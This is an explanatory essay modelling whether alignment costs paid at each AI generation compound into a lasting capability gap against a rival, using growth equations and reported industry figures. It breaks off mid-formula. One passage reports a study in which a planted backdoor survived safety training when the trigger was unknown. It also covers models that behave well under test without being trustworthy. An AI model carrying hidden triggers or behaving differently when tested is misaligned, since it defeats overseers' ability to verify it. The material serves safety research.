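# Whether alignment costs paid at every AI generation compound into a gap that cannot be closed

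## What is a per-generation alignment cost, and why might it compound?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. An alignment cost is what a developer gives up to do that work. A developer may spend extra weeks testing a model before putting it to use, or turn down a training method that would make the model stronger but harder to trust. For a one-off product this would be an ordinary engineering trade-off. But AI developers now use each model to help build the next, so a developer that accepts these costs has to accept them again with every new model, while a rival can skip them every time. The repeated costs might add up to a gap the careful developer can never close, or they might leave it only a few months behind.

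A generation is one model that a developer trains, checks and then uses to help build the next one. A lineage is the chain of models that results. Generations do not always correspond to product versions, because a company may release several versions in a few months without any of them having done much to help build the others.

### How far models already build their successors

Training a new model comes at the end of a long stretch of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's routine. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what works into the main training run. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task, now do much of the coding and troubleshooting but very little of the high-level planning.

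Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure how much of its AI research is done by AI. It rates its research tasks on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

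OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and people still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

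All of these figures are self-reported, and both companies have a stake in them (Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. The share of tasks an AI leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If the steps left to humans are the slow ones, an AI could lead most of the work and speed up the whole only a little.

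The one outside check on the speed itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outside readers have to take a lot of this on trust.

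If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. (Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also get used up first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, and Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty.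 Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

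The compounding worry depends only on a better model today leading to a better or earlier model tomorrow. This falls short of full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," the company wrote.

### The alignment tax, paid in time or in ability

The cost of alignment is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. This can include money, staff time, computing power and lost performance. At one extreme, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Most people in the field expect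 something in between. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between making developers and governments willing to pay the tax and reducing it until paying is no great hardship, which is the work of researchers.

That definition covers a single system. For a lineage it also matters what form the payment takes.

One kind of alignment cost is delay. If a developer tests for longer, reviews more or pauses, each generation arrives later than it could have. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports the details. Anthropic also now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future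 models for 14 days, with safety research exempt, and Amodei wants the US Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The 14-day rule probably delays Anthropic's progress by less than 14 days, since older models can continue the research in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which illustrates that one developer's delay need not hold up another, though it isn't evidence that Google skimps on alignment.

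In a capability sacrifice, the model arrives on time but is weaker than it could have been, because the developer used a less powerful training method or restricted the tools and computing power available to it. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run Astra only in research environments with tighter security. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so effort moved away from the company's strongest model while the total stayed nearly the same. It is not known how much ability Astra lost as a result, and the motive was security at least as much as alignment.

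In practice, a developer can trade one form of cost for the other. Anthropic devoted around 6% of its research computing power to safety work in one week of July 2026, as Raj reports. If a developer took such a share out of a fixed training budget, it could train for longer to make up the difference, which is a slowdown, or stop on schedule with a weaker model. A developer that loses only time ends up with the same model as its rival, but later. If it instead accepts a weaker model and uses that model to do the research for the next generation, part of the loss in ability may carry over.

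### The worry, and the reply to it

Under exponential growth, a developer that grows a little more slowly than its rival holds an ever smaller share of their combined capability. Suppose two developers start level, and the rival doubles its capability every six months. The careful developer adds a month of checks to each doubling, so it needs seven. After three and a half years, the rival has doubled seven times and reached 128 times its starting capability, while the careful developer has doubled six times and reached 64 times. The careful developer now has a third of the total. Its share falls to a fifth after seven years and about 6% after fourteen, even though it keeps improving and its checks still add only a month to each doubling. Any constant shortfall in the growth rate would shrink its share this much if it lasted long enough.

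Research feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, could make alignment costs proportionally larger. 80,000 Hours describes this feedback as a loop that leaves less time each round to verify that the new model is safe. If safety checks add a month to a six-month cycle, a careful developer takes about 17% longer than a rival that skips them. If the cycle shrinks to two months and the checks still take one, the careful developer takes 50% longer.

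The counterargument is that followers can catch up. A developer that has fallen behind can study what the leader has already shown to be possible, hire its staff or read its papers, while the leader has to find each step for itself and may run out of steps. There is some evidence for the copying. Epoch AI reported on its *Our latest work* page in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Gaps of that size are hard to reconcile with the idea that every small disadvantage has been growing unchecked for years.

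These findings are less conclusive than they seem, however. Epoch's comparison is between open and closed models, and an open developer is not necessarily a careful one. Ideas also may not keep spreading as they have. Anthropic, for example, is evidently trying to keep useful knowledge from its competitors. It described its redactions to the METR report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

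The evidence for stalling is weaker. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three possible futures. In one, the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is a fair reading of the trend, though an S-curve also looks exponential early on.

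### Two measures of a gap

People who disagree about whether a gap is growing are sometimes measuring different things. The capability ratio is the rival's capability divided by the careful developer's at the same date. The time lag is how long ago the leading developer had the capability that the trailing one has now. Here are both measures for the two invented developers.

| Time since the start | Capability ratio | Time lag |
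|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 2 | 6 months |
| 7 years | 4 | 12 months |
| 14 years | 16 | 24 months |

The lag grows by the same amount every year, while the ratio grows by the same factor. After fourteen years, the developer is two years behind and the ratio is 16. Someone who watches only the lag may think the gap is survivable, but the ratio makes that seem much less likely.

The ratio and the lag can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the rival hits a ceiling after three and a half years, and the careful developer keeps going and draws level seven months later. Over those seven months, the ratio falls steadily from 2 to 1. The lag grows from six months to seven, because the rival passed each level at its old, faster pace, and then drops to zero when the careful developer draws level.

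A lag is easier to measure than a ratio, since it takes only two dates and a test that both models have taken. A ratio needs a unit of capability. One candidate is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, as in Cotra's calculation. But a lag in months doesn't show how large the gap is unless we also know the speed of progress. A six-month lag is a ratio of 2 if the doubling time is six months, and a ratio of 4 if it is three months. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, a lead of "a few months" for Anthropic now represents about twice as much progress as it did a year earlier.

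### Why the careful lineage has to stay in the race

Many plans for controlling very capable AI rely on AI to do much of the work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full, aligned recursive self-improvement. The plan resembles a proof by induction. People align the first model well enough to trust it with research, that model helps align the second, the second helps align the third, and so on up to systems that humans could not have aligned unaided.

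A chain of models, each meant to align its successor, can break if one of them can build its successor but not align it. This is a real danger because a developer can usually tell whether a new model is more capable, but has a much harder time telling whether it is trustworthy or merely behaves well under test. Even if every model aligns its successor, the careful lineage may produce trustworthy models that are far weaker than the rival's if every generation has an alignment cost and those costs compound. The most powerful systems in the world would then come from a lineage in which nobody had done the alignment work.

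The careful developer does not necessarily have to be in front. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei concedes a company can push the industry towards better practices from second or joint first place. A rival could also adopt the careful developer's alignment methods once they exist, and would have more reason to if they required few resources. Influencing the industry and sharing methods both get harder as the capability ratio between the rival and the careful developer rises. A method that works on one model may fail on a model sixteen times as capable, and the careful developer would have no model of that strength to test it on.

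## How fast does the gap grow if every generation pays the same fraction?

How soon a rival gets sixteen times ahead depends on how much the careful developer loses to alignment at each generation, and on whether that loss carries over to the next. The simplest case assumes that capability grows exponentially forever, neither developer learns from the other, and the careful developer loses the same fraction every generation. Real AI development doesn't meet any of these conditions exactly, but they give a baseline for working out how the answer changes when one of them fails. The two developers and their numbers are again invented.

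### Paying in time

Let each generation multiply capability by m, and let it take the rival T months. If both developers start at a capability of 1, the rival reaches m^(t/T) after t months, because it has gone through t/T generations. Now suppose that a slowdown makes each of the careful developer's generations take (1+s) times as long. In the same t months it gets through only t/((1+s)T) generations. It is therefore (t/T) × s/(1+s) generations short, and each missing generation is worth a factor of m:

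capability ratio = m^((t/T) × s/(1+s))

The time lag is simpler. The careful developer has got as far as the rival had after t/(1+s) months, so

time lag = t × s/(1+s)

Suppose m = 4, T = 6 months and s = 10%, so each generation takes about 18 extra days. A fourfold jump in six months is fast but not absurd if capability means effective compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long a pause between two rival countries could hold, the economist Li Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If methods became twice as efficient over the same six months, effective compute would quadruple.

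After five years, the careful developer is 0.91 generations, or 5.5 months, behind, and the rival is about 3.5 times as capable. After ten years, the careful developer is 10.9 months behind and the capability ratio is about 12. Doubling the time doubles the lag and squares the ratio. With these numbers, the ratio doubles every 33 months, but it would take 25 years to double if the slowdown were 1% instead of 10%.

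The formulas treat capability as rising smoothly, but the gap would look different to someone who sees only finished models. The careful developer finishes its first model 18 days after the rival, and the two are then level for the rest of the cycle. It finishes its second model 37 days late and its third 55 days late, and the delay keeps growing at that rate. For the first two and a half years, an outsider would find the two developers level more often than not. After five and a half years, the careful developer finishes its tenth model just as the rival finishes its eleventh, and from then on it is always at least one generation behind. A few years of near-parity would therefore not be good evidence that the costs aren't compounding.

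A single pause delays all later progress by the same amount, while a slowdown delays each later point more than the one before. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws this distinction for the whole of human history, but it applies equally well to a developer. Ord's example is a 1% speed-up, which saves a year in the first century and ten years in the first millennium. If the careful developer paused once for six months and then kept pace with its rival, it would stay six months behind, at a ratio of 4. That would leave it further behind than the 10% slowdown for the first five and a half years, and less far behind after that.

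Ord also notes that a speed-up which was going to happen anyway only brings progress forward by a fixed amount. Similarly, checks repeated at every generation widen the gap only while one side avoids them. If a law made the rival adopt the same checks after five years, the ratio would stop growing at 3.5. The lag would settle at six months, slightly up from 5.5 because the rival would now be slower too.

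### Paying in ability

In a capability sacrifice, the careful developer gives up a fraction c of each new model's capability. If the next generation builds on the weakened model, the loss is an inherited cost, and after n generations the careful developer has (1−c)^n of the rival's capability. With c = 10% and n = 10, that is 35%. The rival is then 2.9 times as capable, which is about 4.6 months of progress at its pace of one doubling every three months.

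If the loss is not inherited, each new model starts from where the last one would have been without that loss. The rival is then 1.11 times as capable in every generation, and the careful developer stays two weeks behind.

When losses are inherited, the gap grows without limit only if the whole loss carries over. If half of each shortfall carries over, the ratio levels off at 1.23. If nine-tenths does, it levels off at 2.9, the same ratio that full inheritance produces in ten generations. Whether real alignment costs are inherited therefore matters much more than whether c is 8% or 12%.

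| Cost to the careful developer | Ratio after 5 years | Lag after 5 years | Ratio after 10 years | Lag after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation takes 10% longer | 3.5 | 5.5 months | 12 | 10.9 months |
| Every generation is 10% weaker, inherited | 2.9 | 4.6 months | 8.2 | 9.1 months |
| Every generation is 10% weaker, not inherited | 1.11 | 2 weeks | 1.11 | 2 weeks |
| One six-month pause at the start | 4 | 6 months | 4 | 6 months |

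If each generation multiplies capability by four, taking 10% longer over every generation sets a developer back as much as losing about 12% of capability at each generation and carrying that loss forward. The equivalent loss is about 6% if each generation doubles capability, and about 19% if each multiplies it by ten. A developer that expects big jumps should therefore be more reluctant to accept delays.

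### Why the ratio looks alarming and the lag does not

After ten years of the slowdown, the rival is twelve times as capable, yet the careful developer is less than a year behind. Economists met the same puzzle when they compared rich and poor regions. Pavle Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, proposed reporting the time lag alongside the ratio. For steady exponential growth,

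time lag = ln(ratio) / growth rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. In one of Sicherl's examples, men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's, and men had already earned the women's 1976 wage in 1969. The lag was seven years, which implies that wages were growing by about 4.5% a year. Between the two invented AI developers, whose capability doubles every three months or so, the same 37% would be a lag of about six weeks.

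The two measures look so different because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Every doubling of the ratio adds three months to the lag, whether from 1 to 2 or from 32 to 64.

The lag is enough to tell when the careful developer will have a model that can do a particular job. But if the two developers' models have to compete, or one has to guard against the other, the ratio matters, because both models are in use at the same time.

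But the ratio has a weakness too, because it depends on the unit. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. On that assumption, a rival with 12 times the effective compute might do research only 3.5 times as fast. Neither ratio is more correct, but the lag is 10.9 months in either unit.

Sicherl distinguishes two ways to measure the lag: the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. After five years of the slowdown, the first is 5.5 months and the second is six months, because the careful developer moves more slowly than the rival did. With no copying, the second is also what Gan calls the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and remain ahead.

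Catching up with a rival that keeps advancing is much harder. If the careful developer dropped all its checks after five years, it would match the rival's pace and stay 5.5 months behind. Even if its growth rate were then 10% higher than the rival's, it would need another four and a half years to close the gap, by Sicherl's formula for full equality.

Faster growth reduces the time lost to a given sacrifice, because Sicherl's formula divides by the growth rate. The effect on the total gap depends on whether generations become larger or more frequent. If each generation multiplies capability by 16 instead of 4, the ratio after five years of an inherited 10% sacrifice is still 2.9, while the lag halves from 4.6 months to 2.3. If generations stay fourfold but take three months instead of six, the developer again loses half as much time with each sacrifice but makes twice as many of them. After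 five years the lag is still 4.6 months, and the ratio has risen to 8.2. AI that speeds up research by shortening the cycle would therefore leave a careful developer's lag unchanged and make the ratio much worse. Sicherl also warns that a shorter lag is no argument against narrowing the underlying disparity.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that the fraction stays constant. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale (2026) writes the work needed to hold a model to a fixed safety standard as a × N^α, where N is the model's capability and the developer's budget grows in proportion to N. As capability grows, alignment's share of the budget stays the same if α is 1, shrinks if α is below 1, and rises if α is above 1.

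Small differences in the exponent α greatly change the delay. Canale reanalysed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and trained on examples of attacks. The computing power needed to push the attacks' success rate below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. If the careful developer's 10% slowdown followed that exponent, it would fall to 5.7% in the second generation and 3.3% in the third, and the total delay would never exceed 1.4 months. At an exponent of 1.15, which Canale uses only as an illustration, the tenth generation would take the careful developer 65% longer than its rival. The developer would finish that generation 18 months late, compared with six months if the slowdown stayed at 10%.

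The evidence leans towards exponents below 1, but it comes from small experiments. In a pilot on the open Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale found an exponent of about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated risky attitudes. Both exponents rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. The estimate for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89 and too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Safety training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but otherwise it survived at four of the five model sizes.

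If the total work is a sum of terms with different exponents, the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates, so measurements on small models will underestimate the alignment cost for large ones. Canale makes no claim about today's strongest models. He also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback somewhat reduced the ability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models of 13 and 52 billion. With an effect like that, c would be negative, and the careful developer would pull ahead.

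Better methods might not reduce the fraction to zero. In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the effort of pointing an AI at a goal from the disadvantage of having that goal. However easy it was to train, an AI that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that is willing to. Carlsmith also suggests that some competitors may not care whether their successors' values drift, and so save the resources needed to prevent it. A careful developer would have to guard against drift at every generation. If so, the fraction might shrink for years and then level off slightly above zero, and the gap would keep compounding, only more slowly.

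The baseline also assumes, unrealistically, that both developers have equal resources. Under Gan's square-root rule, a careful developer could cancel a 10% slowdown by having 21% more computing power for research than its rival. If it instead sets aside a tenth of its computing power for alignment, the same rule implies that research slows by only about 5%, and the ratio after five years is 2.0 instead of 3.5. A careful developer with less computing power than its rival would do worse than the baseline, and this could easily happen if customers and investors prefer the stronger model.

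The gap need not grow if computing power keeps increasing regardless of what the developer does. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that a laboratory that starts late can then follow the same path as one that started on time, a fixed number of months behind, while using a smaller share of its computing power for research. Computing power in Gan's model quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for research, where the punctual one needed half. It can use the difference for safety every year without falling further behind.

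By the same arithmetic, a developer that always put 10% less computing power into research would never be more than about four weeks behind. The calculation with a constant growth rate puts it three months behind after five years, with the gap still growing. The results differ because that calculation assumes that 10% less computing power lowers the growth rate itself, whereas in Gan's model, outside growth in computing power makes up the 10% after about four weeks. If Gan is right about what drives progress, a recurring loss of computing power has the same effect as a single delay, and the worry about compounding largely goes away for that kind of loss. But this requires the developer in second place to keep buying computers as fast as the leader does, and Gan's model does not include the rival.

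An unequal start changes the size of the gap but not how fast it grows. The initial lag is added to the lag caused by the slowdown, and the initial ratio is multiplied by the ratio the slowdown causes. A careful developer that starts six months behind is 11.5 months behind after five years of the 10% slowdown, and the ratio is about 14. If it starts six months ahead, the rival takes five and a half years to catch up.

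The last simplification is to treat capability as one number, when a developer can be behind in one skill and level in the rest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with their old ones, category by category, and finds that developers improve more where they lag. After allowing for each developer's usual strength in a category, only about 36% of a difference in the old model's score carries over to the new one. The paper found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model. It suggests diminishing returns as one possible cause, since progress may be easier where a model is weak, but observational data can't confirm this. Some of the catching up could also be noise, because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by one nearer the average whatever the developer does.

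If shortfalls in particular skills do fade this quickly, a loss in one of them is closer to the case where losses aren't inherited, and the compounding figures in the table overstate the gap. They would understate it if the careful developer gave up ability in the skill that produces the next model. A model 10% weaker on average might be 30% weaker at AI research, for example because its developer restricts what it may do inside the company. An inherited loss of 30% per generation would leave the careful developer with less than 3% of the rival's ability after ten generations.

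## What changes if progress accelerates or levels off?

A developer that works 10% slower than its rival may end up slightly behind or hopelessly behind, depending on how AI capability grows. The compounding calculation used a constant growth rate. But better AI could make growth speed up, and harder research could make it slow down. One equation covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is a developer's capability and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. k stands for everything about the developer's pace that doesn't depend on its capability, and the careful developer's k is lower than the rival's by a fraction s. If capability goes up by 1%, the rate of progress goes up by p%. Research feedback raises the exponent p, and the increasing difficulty of finding new discoveries lowers it.

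In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to the efficiency of AI methods and call the exponent the total elasticity. If it is above 1, growth accelerates even when a developer adds no staff or computers.

### Three kinds of growth

If the careful developer's k is 10% lower than its rival's, it passes through the same capability levels at nine-tenths of the speed. After ten years, it is where the rival was after nine. As long as k stays constant, the time lag is therefore s × t whatever the value of p, which affects only the capability ratio.

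If p is below 1, the careful developer's capability settles at a constant fraction of the rival's, (1−s)^(1/(1−p)). With s at 10%, that fraction is 81% when p is 0.5 and 35% when p is 0.9. The lag in months keeps growing, but each month of lag represents a smaller percentage difference in capability because percentage growth is slowing.

The corresponding ratios, 1.23 and 2.9, are the same as for a 10% capability sacrifice of which half or nine-tenths carries over to the next generation. They match because a developer with 1% less capability makes progress p% more slowly, so p is equivalent to the share that carries over.

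If p is exactly 1, we are back at constant growth, and the ratio rises exponentially for as long as the disadvantage lasts.

If p is above 1, growth accelerates so sharply that the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date. For example, if p is 1.5 and both developers start at a capability of 1, a rival with a k of 1 per year reaches infinite capability after two years. The careful developer, whose k is 10% lower, reaches it after 2.22 years. This table compares the three kinds of growth for the same two hypothetical developers.

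| Time since the start | Time lag | Ratio if p = 0.5 | Ratio if p = 1 | Ratio if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 months | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| 1.8 years | 2.2 months | 1.10 | 1.20 | 3.6 |
| 1.98 years | 2.4 months | 1.11 | 1.22 | 119 |
| 10 years | 12 months | 1.19 | 2.7 | rival already at infinity |

Between 1.8 and 1.98 years, the lag grows by less than a week, to ten weeks, while the ratio in the last column rises from 3.6 to 119. The careful developer is now 119 times weaker than its rival because the rival made a 119-fold gain in those ten weeks. The careful developer would still need only another 0.22 years, or 11 weeks, to reach the rival's present level.

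No real developer reaches infinity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. The equation is useful for the period before such limits take hold, and the size of the gap depends on how long that period lasts.

Steady exponential progress so far is consistent with a p of 1, but also with a p below 1 if developers keep adding staff and computers, as they have been doing very quickly. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI methods and the research effort behind it both tripled every year. Suppose p is 0.5 and growing inputs keep both developers' capability tripling every year. If the careful developer's k is 10% lower, the ratio of the other developer's capability to its own settles at 1.23,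 and this time the lag stops growing too, at ten weeks. Gan's model gave a fixed lag for much the same reason.

This requires the careful developer's inputs to grow as fast as the rival's. A company with a stronger model may earn more and buy more computers, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening at individual AI firms already. If so, a developer that falls behind in capability also falls behind in computing power, and the gap can start compounding again even though the research itself has a p below 1.

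### If the rival hits a ceiling

Suppose that in the p = 1.5 example, no available method can take capability above 100. The rival reaches that limit after 1.8 years, when the ratio of its capability to the careful developer's peaks at 3.6. The ratio falls to 1 ten weeks later, when the careful developer reaches the limit after two years.

If the ceiling is 10,000 instead, the ratio peaks at 119 and the careful developer catches up after 11 weeks. Making the ceiling a hundred times higher adds about a week to the time needed to catch up and multiplies the peak ratio by 33. A slowdown therefore leaves no lasting capability gap once both developers reach the same ceiling, unless the rival can do something decisive while it is briefly far ahead.

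A capability sacrifice, by contrast, persists after progress levels off. A developer that gives up 10% of every model's ability levels off at 90% of the ceiling, so the ratio of its rival's capability to its own stays at 1.11. This is true even of an inherited sacrifice, because the careful developer keeps improving after its rival has stopped and makes up every accumulated loss except the one in its latest model. The outcome is worse if being careful means never using some method that raises the ceiling itself. If the rival's ceiling is twice as high, the ratio ends at 2 and stays there for as long as the careful developer avoids the method.

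Real ceilings are probably less abrupt. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models progress that gets steadily harder as capability approaches a limit. In its reference case without research feedback, capability covers half the distance to the limit in 24 years and four-fifths in 96. Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration and measures capability on a logarithmic scale. A developer working 10% slower would have covered 47.4% of the distance when its faster rival reached 50%, and 78.3% when the rival reached 80%. The capability gap shrinks by about a third between those points, even though the time lag grows from 2.4 years to 9.6.

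A plateau may also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, the limit applies to one way of doing AI research, and a new architecture or training method can raise it. Progress could then come in several bursts separated by plateaus. A slower developer would catch up during each plateau and fall behind again in each burst.

### Why progress might level off

One reason to expect a slowdown is that research gets harder. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more effort. But humans did the research in those fields, and an advance such as a better crop did not add researchers. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce.

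*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a toy model to compare the two effects. The model starts with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

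If progress fizzles, capability still rises, but more slowly, so a slower developer eventually trails the leader by a constant ratio instead of catching up.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments become the bottleneck, extra AI researchers will mostly be waiting for computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their main model it is a good substitute, but in a version where experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow, it is hardly a substitute at all. The data are consistent with both results, and which one is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

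There is some evidence that small experiments can predict how large models will behave. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of its 2023 model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but Chan and colleagues observe that the same efficiency gains go into the largest training runs, so an experiment at that scale takes as big a share of the available computers as before.

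Some methods help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods are useless until the developer has enough computers to use them. In that case, capability would stop growing if the supply of computers did. Researchers may have found such methods because they were working with ever larger computers, and might otherwise have found different ones.

A limit on computing power would hold a careful developer and its rival to the same level only if they had similar amounts of it. A careful developer with half the computers might be held to a lower level permanently. Politics could affect the supply of computing power as much as technology does. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

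A shortage of data could have a similar effect. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This is harder in biology, where a check may require a slow laboratory experiment. AI research is closer to coding, so a data shortage could slow AI in medicine without slowing the loop in which AI improves AI.

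Progress could also stall because AI is good at only some of the research. Suppose training a model has two stages that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce growth spurts, which end when the stage that AI can't improve uses most of the computing power. A spurt would last longer if AI learned to improve the other stage before it ran out of improvements to the first, but nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

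Physical limits will eventually stop progress, but they may be a long way off. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches them. A factor of about 100,000 would make AI training as efficient as human learning, and a further factor of about ten million would take it beyond that, though these figures are very uncertain. Better chip designs could add a factor of about a million. There is no obvious reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

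So physical limits offer little reassurance to a careful developer worried about the peak ratio. With a ceiling a trillion times above the starting point, the ratio in the p = 1.5 example peaks at ten billion, and the careful developer still catches up in under 12 weeks. These figures are not a forecast, because they depend on the rival improving continuously, while real developers have to spend time training each model.

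### If generations keep getting shorter

Training a leading model now takes about three months or longer. Better methods could shorten that, because developers can use them to save time as well as to build stronger models. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a developer could split between a training run three times shorter and ten times more effective compute.

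Suppose the rival's first generation takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. All its generations together then take at most 6/(1−0.7) = 20 months, however many there are. If each generation takes the careful developer 10% longer, its total is at most 22 months. The delays shrink as the generations get shorter, so they never add up to more than two months.

Suppose the careful developer instead spends two weeks checking each model before using it for research, and does nothing else during that time. The check takes two weeks even if progress accelerates.

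| Generation | Rival's length | Delay from a 10% slowdown | Two-week check as a share of the rival's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 183 days | 18 days | 8% |
| 4th | 63 days | 6 days | 22% |
| 7th | 21 days | 2 days | 65% |
| 9th | 11 days | 1 day | 133% |
| 12th | 4 days | 9 hours | 388% |

At first it hardly matters whether the developer has the 10% slowdown or the fixed check. After 20 months it has finished six generations with the slowdown and five with the check. With the slowdown, it then completes all of its remaining generations in the next two months, while with the check each generation still takes at least two weeks. If progress ran out after 20 generations, the developer would get there two months after its rival with the slowdown and nine months after it with the check.

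The rival's generations can't keep getting shorter forever either. If training time keeps each one to at least a month, the rival grows at a constant rate again from the seventh generation on, and the two-week check adds 46% to the length of each generation, up from 8% originally. If each generation multiplies capability by four, the ratio of the rival's capability to the careful developer's then doubles about every seven weeks. To avoid this, the careful developer would have to speed up its checks as fast as the rival speeds up its research, or get the rival to accept the same minimum wait.

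Burtsev includes such delays explicitly. His model has a reproduction number, by analogy with the one for epidemics:

R = χ × a / σ

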